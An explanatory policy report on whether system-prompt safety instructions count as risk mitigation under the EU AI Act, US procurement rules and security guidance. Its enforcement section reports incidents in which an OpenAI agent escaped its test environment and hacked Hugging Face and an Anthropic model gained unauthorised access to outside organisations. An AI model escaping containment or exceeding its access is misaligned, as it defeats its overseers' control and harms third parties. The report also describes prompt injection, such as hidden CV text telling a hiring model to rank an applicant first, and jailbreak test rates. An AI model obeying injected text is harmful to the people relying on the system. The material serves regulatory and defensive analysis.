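
Suppose a company called Larkfield has trained a model that can find and exploit flaws in business software. It plans to offer the model in a chat app and through an API, where customers write their own system prompts. Its main safeguard is an instruction in the app's system prompt to refuse to help attack other people's computers. Larkfield keeps the model's weights on its own servers.

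Measure 4.1 requires Larkfield to have measurable tiers because cyberattacks are one of the chapter's four named risks. The model's abilities put it in a tier where Larkfield's own rules allow each product to answer at most 5% of 1,000 serious attack requests, even when testers use jailbreaks. The invented results below show the share of requests the model answers.

| Version tested | Plain requests | With jailbreaks |
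|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 1% | 12% |
| No prompt, no filter | 30% | 45% |
| Prompt and filter | 0% | 2% |
| Filter only | 1% | 4% |

At first, Larkfield has no filter. The instruction cuts the rate on plain requests from 30% to 1%. But Measure 5.1 requires robustness under attack, and with jailbreaks the app answers 12% of requests, more than twice the limit. The interface's rate is 45%, because a customer can leave the instruction out. Under Measure 4.2, Larkfield can't release either product yet. Inserting the instruction into every request on the interface would only lower its rate to 12%, the same as the app's.

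Larkfield then adds a filter to both products. With jailbreaks, the rate falls to 2% in the app and 4% on the interface, so both are now under the limit. The interface has a margin of only one percentage point, though. With 1,000 independent requests, the 95% confidence interval around 4% runs from about 2.8% to 5.2%:

0.04 ± 1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 1000) ≈ 0.04 ± 0.012

Sampling error alone means the true rate could be above the limit, even before Larkfield accounts for attackers more skilled than its testers. Larkfield could run more tests, improve the filter, or open the interface only to vetted customers at first. The last option is one of the examples in Measure 5.1.

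The filter also changes how much testing the instruction needs. Without the instruction, the rate with jailbreaks would rise from 2% to 4%, still below the limit. The decision to release the app now depends mainly on the filter, so under Appendix 3.3 the filter needs the deeper testing. If Larkfield had set its limit at 3%, the app would pass only with the instruction, which would then need thorough testing too.

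In its Model Report, Larkfield supplies the app's prompt and explains that customers write the prompts on the interface. Suppose its helpful-only version answers 95% of the requests. Larkfield could truthfully report that its mitigations together cut the rate in the app from 95% to 2%. Only the ablation shows that, with the filter running, the instruction accounts for two percentage points of that reduction, which is roughly the most credit it should get. Larkfield also has to name the conditions that would undermine its case, such as a filter failure, and Measure 7.6 would require it to update the report if one of them occurred.

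### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Providers have until 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began in August 2025, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, seems to fall into that group.

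The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

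Since then, public attention has centred on two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but that the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models.

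The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices after the incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only requested information and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing.

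None of this shows whether the AI Office would count a system prompt instruction as risk mitigation, or what proof it would want. A question about safety practices could have led a company to describe its prompts, but public accounts of the requests don't mention system prompts. The two incidents concern how companies contain their models during tests.

The AI Office can check what providers tell it. In an open letter Uuk describes, civil society groups and researchers point out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and they urge the EU to build the capacity to check claims such as evaluation results. Article 92 already lets the Commission evaluate models itself. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a regulation in force since 10 August sets out the technical means providers must use to give access and how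 the Commission appoints independent experts. If that access includes the public version of a model without its system prompt, the AI Office could run the ablation itself.

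## How does EU product law rank an instruction among risk controls?

Article 55 covers companies that make the most capable models, but many businesses build products on someone else's model. A product that ranks job applicants or marks exams, for example, may be a "high-risk AI system" under a separate part of the AI Act. Its provider, usually the company that develops it and sells it under its own name, will have to manage its risks under Article 9. These duties don't begin until December 2027, so regulators have yet to apply them to a system prompt.

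Article 9(5) requires the residual risk to be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The wording on the European Commission's *Article 9* page sets out three kinds of measure:

- (a) design and development that eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible"
- (b) where appropriate, mitigation and control measures for risks that the provider cannot eliminate
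- (c) information for deployers, the organisations that use the system, and training where appropriate

Article 9(5) reserves control measures for the risks that remain after design, though it doesn't explicitly call this an order of priority. Two other EU product laws explicitly rank the same three steps. The 2023 Machinery Regulation, which Certifico reproduces, requires manufacturers to apply them "in the order given". The Medical Devices Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), lists them "in the following order of priority".

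### Why design comes first

The international standard for machine safety, ISO 12100, explains the order. Standards Malaysia's *MS ISO 12100:2012* (2012), a national edition with the same technical content, calls the steps inherently safe design, safeguarding and information for use. Suppose two moving parts could crush a worker's hand. A designer could remove the hazard by widening the gap so that a hand fits through safely. Putting a guard around the parts or printing a warning in the manual would leave the hazard in place.

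According to the standard, design measures are likely to remain effective, but guards can fail or people can bypass them, and users may not follow the information they are given. The standard therefore doesn't allow a manufacturer to use information in place of a design measure or a guard. The ranking depends on how each kind of measure fails, so a regulator can decide where a system prompt belongs in it by examining how the prompt fails.

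### Can a manufacturer claim credit for a warning?

In medical devices, experts have disagreed about whether a warning reduces risk. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for devices, uses the same three steps and treats "information for safety" as a risk control. In 2012, after the Commission objected to how far the standard covered EU directives, a new European edition revised the annexes that compare the standard with the directives. Annex ZA (in the version from the Slovenian standards institute, SIST, 2012) states that manufacturers "shall not attribute any additional risk reduction" to information they give users.

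The annex based this conclusion on an interpretation of the directive and cited no evidence that warnings fail. The directive required manufacturers to tell users about residual risks, which are by definition the risks that remain after all control measures. On the annex's reading, telling users about these risks therefore could not reduce them further.

Two years later, a working group of industry associations and notified bodies, the organisations that check devices before sale, proposed a narrower reading. The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014) distinguishes instructions from disclosures. An instruction not to reuse a needle can count as a control measure if the manufacturer shows that it is effective, because it tells the user how to avoid harm. A statement that some patients develop a rash does not count,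 because it only discloses a risk. The paper notes that the Commission had not accepted this reading.

EU law later adopted a similar distinction in the 2017 regulation, which lists information for safety as the third step and covers informing users of residual risks in a separate sentence. ISO published a new edition of the standard in 2019, and SIST withdrew the 2012 edition the following April. In December 2021, a European amendment added annexes for the current regulations. According to BSI's *European standard for risk management of medical devices is amended*, these annexes show a stronger match between the standard and the law.

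*Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, by van Vroonhoven, the convener of the working group behind the standard, describes safety information as a control measure. Manufacturers must verify that each control measure works.

The 2012 annex is therefore a poor precedent for giving system prompts no credit. It has been replaced, and its argument was about telling users about risks, which a safety instruction to a model does not do. The newer approach allows credit if there is proof of effectiveness. Under the AI Act, information also seems to count as a way to reduce risk. Article 9(3), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate through design, development or "the provision of adequate technical information".

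### Design, control measure or warning?

Suppose the provider of a tool that uses a language model to rank job applicants worries that the model will mark down older people. The provider could delete birth dates and graduation years from each CV before the model reads it. It could run a separate program that compares shortlisting rates by age and holds back lopsided results. It could warn employers about the problem. It could also add "Do not take age into account" to the system prompt.

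One can reasonably argue that a system prompt instruction is part of the design, because the provider writes it while developing the system and it changes how the system behaves. ISO 12100:2010 covers control software under inherently safe design. A draft revision (ISO, 2025) defines inherently safe design as changing a machine's "design or operating characteristics" without guards or protective devices, and a prompt fits that definition fairly well.

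But the sentence leaves the applicant's age in the CV, where the model can still use it. Deleting the dates removes most of that information, although the model might still infer age from career length. The ISO draft also moves control systems, including their software, from the design step to the safeguarding step. Its list of changes includes no reason for this, but the move weakens the analogy between a prompt and inherently safe design.

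A control measure reduces the harm from a hazard that is still there, and the sentence in the prompt is supposed to do this. It differs from a machine guard, which can keep a hand away from a blade even when the machine malfunctions, because a prompt works only through the model whose behaviour it is meant to restrain. The program that compares shortlisting rates is closer to a guard because it can catch the model's mistakes.

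The instruction also resembles a warning because both are text that may not be followed, which is why ISO 12100 ranks information last. Legally, though, the instruction differs from a warning because it is addressed to neither users nor deployers. The ISO draft defines information for use as conveying information "to the user", and Article 9(5)(c) concerns deployers.

This difference also matters in practice. A manufacturer can run the exact model and prompt on thousands of CVs before selling the tool, whereas it can't know how every future user will react to a warning label. But applicants can put text in a CV that conflicts with the instruction, while they have no way to rewrite a warning label.

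The instruction seems to fit best as a control measure, though a weak one because it depends on the model. If it counted as design, a provider could claim to have met its first duty by typing one line, even when it could easily have deleted the dates. Article 9(5)(a) refers to technical feasibility, not cost, so a provider would find it hard to defend the instruction just because it was cheaper.

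A provider might object to testing the tool without the sentence, and could cite Van Vroonhoven, who discourages manufacturers from estimating the theoretical risk of a device without a control measure that is always part of it. That advice makes sense for the insulation on a live wire, because its effect is well understood and nobody will leave it out. It is less convincing for a sentence whose effect varies between models and which someone can edit after the sale.

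Machine safety standards offer a better guide to such changes. The 2010 edition of ISO 12100 recommends preventing users from reprogramming application software or, if they need to reprogram it, restricting access to the safety functions with locks or passwords. The 2025 draft requires manufacturers to validate remote software updates that can affect safety. A provider's edit to a safety instruction on its own servers is very similar to such an update.

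### What Article 15 adds

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. The provider must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The hiring tool's figures apply to one combination of model and prompt, so if the provider changes either, it needs to check that the figures still hold.

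Systems must also cope as well as possible with errors and inconsistencies, and Article 15 mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to do this. The sentence about age provides no backup, so if the model doesn't follow it, only a separate check, such as the program that compares shortlisting rates, can catch the mistake.

The cybersecurity requirement covers inputs designed to make a model make a mistake. For example, an applicant might hide white text in a CV telling the model to rank them first. A provider that relied on an instruction to ignore such text would need to show that the instruction withstands these attempts.

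Article 15 sets no numerical threshold, but Article 9(8) requires the provider to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it has defined beforehand. The provider can't first measure how often the hiring tool penalises older applicants and then decide what rate is acceptable.

### When does a new prompt make a customer the provider?

An employer that uses the hiring tool is normally a deployer, which has lighter duties than a provider. Under Article 25, it becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a "substantial modification" to one, or changes the purpose of another AI system in a way that makes that system high-risk. The original provider then loses that status for that system, but normally has to cooperate with the new provider.

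The original conformity assessment checks the system against the Act's requirements. A later modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

This definition doesn't mention weights or training, so a new prompt can be a substantial modification. An employer that writes a prompt turning a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants has probably changed the chatbot's purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system, even if the chatbot wasn't high-risk before.

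A separate test determines whether a business becomes the provider of the underlying general-purpose model. Under the indicative threshold in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a business becomes a model provider if its modification takes more than one third of the computation used to train the original model. Writing a prompt takes no training computation, so it falls below this threshold.

Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below the threshold too. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on 10 million tokens would therefore take about:

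6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations

If the original training took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be about 6.7 × 10²⁴, around a million times higher. This rule therefore gives a typical business no reason to choose prompting over fine-tuning.

### Could firms choose prompts to avoid duties?

Article 25 may give deployers a reason to choose prompting over fine-tuning. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, examine "avoision", conduct that complies with the letter of a law but undermines its purpose. They suggest that a deployer might prompt a high-risk system so that it can argue it made no substantial modification, even when fine-tuning would have the same effect.

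The savings could be large, since one estimate they cite puts the cost of bringing some AI systems into compliance at up to €400,000. They also cite criticism that the standard for substantial modification is not "measurable and discernible", which would give a deployer room to argue that its changes are not substantial. The original provider may have the opposite incentive, because describing the intended purpose narrowly can make a customer with a different use more likely to take over the provider's duties.

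Yew and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that little avoision of the AI Act has been documented so far. They rely partly on examples from other fields, such as a Chrysler car designed to count as a light truck under US environmental rules. A business may also choose a prompt simply because it is quick, cheap and easy to undo, so the choice alone is not evidence of avoidance.

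The tactic looks weak as a legal argument, because the definition depends on what a change does. If a prompt and fine-tuning affect compliance equally, the method should not matter. Detection is a bigger problem, since fine-tuning produces new weights and usually leaves records of a training run, while an employer can edit a prompt in a minute without anyone outside knowing. A deployer that wanted to avoid the duties would probably do better by going unnoticed than by arguing its case.

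Regulators should also apply Articles 9 and 25 consistently. If they accept under Article 9 that the provider's instruction greatly reduces age discrimination, they should not treat a customer's deletion of it as a minor change under Article 25.

### The same change made in two ways

Suppose a retailer buys the hiring tool and wants staff who will stay. It first adds a sentence to the system prompt: "Prefer people likely to remain for ten years." Later it deletes the sentence and instead fine-tunes the model on the retailer's past hiring decisions, using the 10 million tokens from the calculation above.

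After each change, it tests the tool on 500 pairs of CVs that differ only in clues about age. The results are invented.

| | Original tool | Added sentence | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger applicants shortlisted | 30% | 34% | 34% |
| Older applicants shortlisted | 29% | 22% | 22% |
| Operations used in the retailer's training | 0 | 0 | 6 × 10¹⁸ |

Either way, the gap between the age groups grows from one percentage point to twelve. If the provider foresaw neither change in the original assessment, both are probably substantial modifications, because they bring back a risk that the provider had reduced in order to comply. Either change would then make the retailer the provider of the hiring system, but not of the underlying model.

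The answer could change if the original provider had planned for customers to add preferences about length of service and had assessed the tool with them. The added sentence would then not be a substantial modification, and the original provider would remain responsible for a system that disadvantages older applicants. Fine-tuning would still be a substantial modification unless the provider had planned for that too. Prompting and fine-tuning can therefore have the same effect but different legal results if the assessment covered only one of them.

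This gives the provider a good reason to specify which parts of the prompt customers may edit and to lock the rest. Even a customer that remains a deployer must follow the instructions for use under Article 26, so it could breach the Act by editing the prompt against those instructions.

### Dates and standards

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the AI Act that took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). The new date for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, it is 2 August 2028. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) lists machinery as a special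 case.

Article 111(2) generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. This could give providers another reason to edit a prompt instead of retraining a model. But a provider that had called its prompt part of the design under Article 9 would find it hard to argue that rewriting the prompt left the design unchanged.

The Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write technical standards for the Act. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding duties. *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (Data Protection Report, July 2026) explained that the postponement would give the standards committee time to publish them. Those standards could settle which step of Article 9(5) covers a system prompt and how a provider should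 test it. In the meantime, a provider can borrow the methods of ISO 12100 and ISO 14971, but following them does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

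## What do US rules and security standards say about system prompts?

The US federal government has dealt with system prompts mainly as a buyer of AI. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

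The order and the rules that implement it are a rare case of a government naming the system prompt as evidence of how a model behaves, though neither principle is about preventing cyberattacks or loss of control.

### Disclosure as a way to comply

The order directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies spend money, to write guidance. The guidance had to let vendors be transparent about ideological judgements through "disclosure of the LLM's system prompt, specifications, evaluations, or other relevant documentation" and, where practicable, avoid requiring them to reveal model weights.

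Disclosure can help here because the neutrality principle is partly about concealment. If a prompt instructs a model to favour one side of a debate about taxes, a user who has read the prompt can discount the answers. But publishing a safety instruction, such as a rule against stating drug doses, doesn't make a dose any less dangerous if the model states it anyway.

Even for neutrality, the disclosure option has gaps. The word "or" seems to allow a vendor to hand over evaluations and keep its prompt private. A vendor that shows the prompt to an agency has not necessarily shown it to users, the people the principle mentions. A prompt also does not reveal what a model learned in training. One of the order's examples is an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in images, which the order attributes to how developers trained it. An agency could have read that model's entire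 system prompt without finding the cause.

### What can an agency conclude from the prompt?

OMB issued its guidance, memorandum M-26-04, on 11 December 2025. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets a minimum list of things agencies must request from every vendor of a language model:

- an acceptable use policy
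- a model, system or data card
- resources for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report bad outputs

System prompts are on a second, optional list, for agencies that decide they need more information for a particular use. OMB suggests that agencies may need it for models that serve the public. The list includes "system-level prompts" with guidelines for answering users, especially when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It also includes the types of output that filters restrict, the use of red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and the methods and results of bias evaluations.

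OMB's memorandum lists both prompts and filters under "Pre-Training and Post-Training Activities", although neither changes the model's weights. The heading is probably just loosely worded, but it means the memorandum gives agencies no reason to treat an instruction in a prompt differently from a change made through training.

The neutrality principle prohibits only *intentional* encoding of partisan judgements, so an agency that obtains the prompt can learn something relevant about the vendor's intentions. A line favouring one party would be strong evidence of a breach, but the absence of such a line is much weaker evidence of neutrality, because bias could come from training and a model may not follow an instruction to be balanced.

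The agency needs the evaluations to find out how the model behaves. OMB's example is testing pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask a model to summarise the case for one party's policy, then do the same for the other party's, and compare the answers' length, tone and number of caveats. A consistent difference over many pairs suggests bias. Because this tests the whole product, the agency would have to repeat it without the balance instruction to learn what the instruction contributes. The memorandum doesn't mention that comparison.

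The agency may also be dealing with several prompts. OMB points out that agencies often buy models through resellers, who may know less about a model than its developer does. The optional list therefore covers any system prompts, fine-tuning or filters a reseller has added. It also covers tools that let a customer add its own instructions to the base prompt. A bias evaluation that the developer ran with its own prompt may not describe the product after a reseller and a customer have added their instructions.

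These disclosures can have financial consequences. Agencies should make the relevant requirements material to eligibility and payment, and the order requires contracts to charge the vendor for decommissioning costs if an agency terminates for noncompliance. M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

### The Energy Department's contract clause

The Department of Energy turned the memorandum into contract terms in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May. The letter covers purchases in which AI is a predominant function. For now, it excludes management and operating contracts, under which contractors run most of the department's national laboratories.

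The attached clause follows OMB's two lists closely. Contractors must always provide documents such as a use policy and a description of known risks. If the government asks, they must also provide information "sufficient to describe" the system prompts and safety policies that "materially affect model behavior". A contractor could argue that a summary is enough. By contrast, the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to include the system prompt in the report they send to the AI Office.

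The word "materially" also leaves the contractor to judge which prompts matter. Since an instruction's effect varies between models, a contractor that took the clause seriously would need to test the model with and without the prompt.

The clause is weakest on notice of changes. Contractors must give advance written notice of material changes to the model's architecture, training data, safety policies or content-moderation settings that are likely to affect accuracy, neutrality or safety. The list omits system prompts, although they are the easiest thing to change. Rewriting a safety instruction might count as changing a safety policy, but a contractor could dispute that. Adding "system prompts" to the list would make clear that the notice requirement covers them.

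The clause also accepts different kinds of repair for the same problem. If the department finds repeated inaccuracies, the contractor may respond with configuration changes, further training or better documentation. For systematic bias, the contractor may adjust the model or its configuration. A new line in the prompt would probably qualify as a configuration change. That may fix the problem, but the department would have to rerun the failed test to find out, and the clause requires re-verification only once a year unless the government specifies otherwise.

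### State laws and the White House accord

Two state laws deal more directly with severe risks. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, places most of its duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, apply mitigations and, before deploying a model, review whether those mitigations are adequate. The framework must also describe how they use third parties to assess the mitigations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law.

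Neither law singles out system prompts or ranks them below changes made through training, so a developer could list a safety instruction among its mitigations and explain why it considers the instruction adequate. In California, the difference between prompting and training matters mainly for deciding which models the law covers, because computation used for fine-tuning counts towards the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and writing a prompt uses no training computation.

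SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer might find it hard to show that its statement was reasonable if it claimed that a system prompt greatly reduced such a risk but had never run the model without the prompt.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Its signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Under the accord, companies should have four layers of oversight: internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems (Mascellino,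 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

As Mascellino describes them, none of these layers distinguishes prompts from training. The accord concerns whether a company's controls work, whatever they are. If a company counted a system prompt among its controls, the outside auditor would have to assess whether the prompt works, which is more than OMB requires of an agency. How much the auditor could learn would depend on its access to the company's systems.

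### Why security experts don't rely on the prompt

Security guidance is much less favourable to system prompts. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks. Its *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or rely on it as a security control.

One of OWASP's examples is a bank's chatbot whose prompt contains a daily transaction limit of $5,000. If the prompt leaks, an attacker can learn the limit and try to get around it. OWASP argues that leaving the model to enforce the limit is a bigger problem than the leak, because attackers can work out many of a prompt's rules by talking to the model and watching how it responds. If the bank's payment software adds up the day's transactions and rejects any that would take the total above $5,000, the limit holds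 whatever the model writes.

OWASP therefore recommends running critical controls, such as checks on what each user may see or do, outside the model in a "deterministic, auditable manner". Deterministic means the same input always gives the same result. For harmful content, OWASP recommends an independent system that inspects the model's output.

OWASP says training can be effective but does not guarantee that a model will always behave as intended. It also rules out leaving critical controls to the model "either through the system prompt or otherwise". A developer that moved the $5,000 limit from the prompt into the training data would still be going against this advice, because access rights and spending limits need to be enforced outside the model.

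OWASP (2026) dates its next edition to 3 August. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, that edition renames *system prompt leakage* to *hidden context exposure*, to cover any text that developers give a model but don't intend users to see. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports OWASP's advice that hidden context should not be the "sole security control" for authorisation or enforcing policy. If that is close to OWASP's own wording, it is slightly softer than the 2025 entry and allows a prompt to be one of several controls.

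Prompt injection, in which a user or outside text makes a model behave in ways its developer did not intend, again tops OWASP's list of LLM risks for 2026. Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to stop these attacks, so few successful ones reach public databases. This is plausible but hard to test, because the count would also be low if the danger were smaller than practitioners believe. The case for distrusting prompts rests more on how models work than on the number of incidents.

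### Can a model separate instructions from data?

The clearest account of that case is *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and written by David C, its technical director for platforms research.

SQL injection is an older attack on websites that use databases. A vulnerable site inserts a visitor's text directly into a database command, so a visitor who types part of a command can make the database run it. The established remedy is the parameterised query, in which the site sends the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never interprets the text as a command.

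David C argues that language models have no equivalent remedy, because a model only predicts the next token from the text so far. One of the post's examples is hidden text in a CV, which could mislead a hiring tool. Developers can mark the CV as data or train the model to give priority to the real instructions. These methods make an attack harder, but the underlying technology does not enforce the distinction they add between data and instructions.

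David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. The post describes language models as "inherently confusable", unlike ordinary software with this problem, which can be fixed. Developers should therefore treat prompt injection as a residual risk and limit the damage it can do. For example, a model that reads emails from strangers should lose access to any tool that the developer would not let a stranger use. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for it.

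The post recommends some measures that only lower the chance of a successful attack, and it doesn't claim that instructions are useless. Its warnings are about filters that block known attack phrases, which attackers can reword, and products that claim to stop such attacks completely.

Security standards do treat system prompts as important to document. The UK government's voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI, published in January 2025, includes a principle on documenting data, models and prompts. The European standards body ETSI based its technical specification TS 104 223 on that code. Both recommend that developers keep an audit log of changes to system prompts, which would supply what the Energy Department's clause leaves out. David C says the post's advice aligns with the ETSI specification, so the same body of guidance can recommend recording every change to a prompt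 and also warn developers not to depend on the prompt.

### Useful disclosure, weak protection

An agency that reads a system prompt under the procurement rules in M-26-04 wants to know what the vendor intended, and the prompt helps show that even if the model ignores half of it. But a security engineer needs to know how the system behaves when someone is trying to break it, and can't learn that from reading the prompt.

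Disclosing a system prompt could help attackers, and OWASP lists the exposure of internal rules as a risk. But attackers can already partly reconstruct a prompt, so keeping it secret offers limited protection. A regulator could reasonably accept confidential disclosure instead of publication, but should be sceptical of a vendor that refuses to disclose its prompt at all.

Applying the security advice to every safety instruction would also be a mistake. Suppose a federal agency buys a chatbot that answers questions about grants and can look up applications. Its system prompt contains two rules: "Present the main arguments on both sides of disputed policy questions" and "Show applicants only their own files."

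The second rule protects private data, and an attacker can keep trying until one attempt works. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

An instruction that works 99% of the time therefore gives almost no protection against a persistent attacker. A simple alternative is for the agency's software to give the lookup tool the logged-in applicant's identity and block access to any file but that applicant's, so the model never receives the data it is supposed to withhold.

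The first rule differs on both counts. If 1% of answers are one-sided, the other 99% are still balanced, and a user who provokes a slanted answer has mostly misled only themselves. Simple code can't judge whether an answer is fair, and a filter that tried to would probably be another language model that makes its own errors. For this rule, the agency could reasonably give the instruction some credit if prompt-pair tests, run with and without the instruction, showed that it made answers more balanced. For the rule about files, the agency should give the instruction no credit and check the lookup tool instead.

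## How reliably do models follow safety instructions in ordinary use?

A model can break a rule in its system prompt even when nobody is trying to make it. This can happen when the prompt contains dozens of other rules, the conversation is long, or a user innocently asks for something the rule forbids. Most users are not attackers, so a developer that wants regulators to accept an instruction as evidence of risk mitigation needs to know how often the model breaks it in ordinary use.

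### Tests built from real chatbots

Mu and colleagues based their tests on real system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, where customers publish their own versions of ChatGPT, and HuggingChat, Hugging Face's chat service. The prompts contained an average of 5.1 rules that a model could clearly follow or break. In one prompt, the model must play a duck in Baltimore's harbour that can only quack and describe its movements.

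The researchers set aside 14 prompts for two tests. For the first, they wrote 239 cases by hand. The user's message fits the prompt's rules in some cases and conflicts with them in others, but it never uses a jailbreak. For the second, they wrote 504 cases that show the model up to 20 examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, to test whether it still follows its prompt afterward. GPT-4o graded the replies and agreed with the researchers' own labels on 94% of a sample. The table shows how often each model passed.

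| Model | Handwritten cases | Distracting examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.3% | 54.6% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 83.3% | 81.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50.2% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 46.9% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 47.3% | 61.9% |
| The same Llama model after fine-tuning | 66.9% | 81.0% |

The researchers fine-tuned the Llama model in two stages. They first trained it on good replies to a varied set of prompts, including 1,850 from the two platforms. They then used direct preference optimisation, which shows the model pairs of replies and adjusts its weights to favour the better one. Together, the two stages raised both scores by about 19 points, enough for a small model to match GPT-4o on the handwritten cases and beat it on the distracting ones. But the first stage alone cut the score on the distracting cases from 61.9% to 29.2%. Training meant to make a model follow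 its system prompt can therefore make it worse at this in some situations, so a developer has to test for that too.

Reasoning helped more on some tests than on others. OpenAI's o3-mini did best but still failed one in six of the handwritten cases. DeepSeek R1 handled distraction much better than V3, which doesn't reason first, but was no better on the handwritten cases. Mu and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model find the relevant rule in a long context more than it helps the model decide whether to follow the rule or the user. They also note that R1's format puts the system prompt before the conversation without marking it as a system prompt, and infer that DeepSeek did not prioritize following it.

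They also tried a method that leaves the weights alone, called classifier-free guidance. For each new token, software runs the model with the system prompt *s* and again without it, then exaggerates the difference. Leaving out the earlier tokens of the reply, the adjusted score for a token *y* is:

score(y) = log P(y | u) + γ [log P(y | s, u) − log P(y | u)]

Setting γ to 1 gives the ordinary model. Higher values raised the Llama model's score on the handwritten cases from 47.3% to 57.7%, which suggests the prompt had been influencing the model in the right direction, but often too weakly.

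All these models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. But the differences between the percentages again show that one model's result does not reliably predict another's.

### What happens when a prompt has many rules?

Safety instructions usually share a prompt with rules about tone, format and tools. Mu and colleagues tested how the number of rules affects compliance by adding between 1 and 20 rules to a text adventure game, each telling the model to output specific text under particular conditions. They triggered each rule in turn and ran each model 100 times for each number of rules. The pass rates of all five models fell towards zero as the number of rules rose, even though the rules did not conflict and no user was hostile.

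A model passed only if it followed every rule, so the result may overstate how often models break any one rule. If failures are independent, a model that follows each of the 20 rules 90% of the time will follow all of them in only 12% of runs. A regulator interested in one safety instruction needs the failure rate for that instruction.

More recent results also show that models become less likely to follow every rule as the number of rules grows. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write short essays under 10 to 160 rules, such as a word limit, a required closing sentence and lists of forbidden words. A program checked every rule. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 followed all of them in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. No model followed all 80 rules in more than 2% of its essays.

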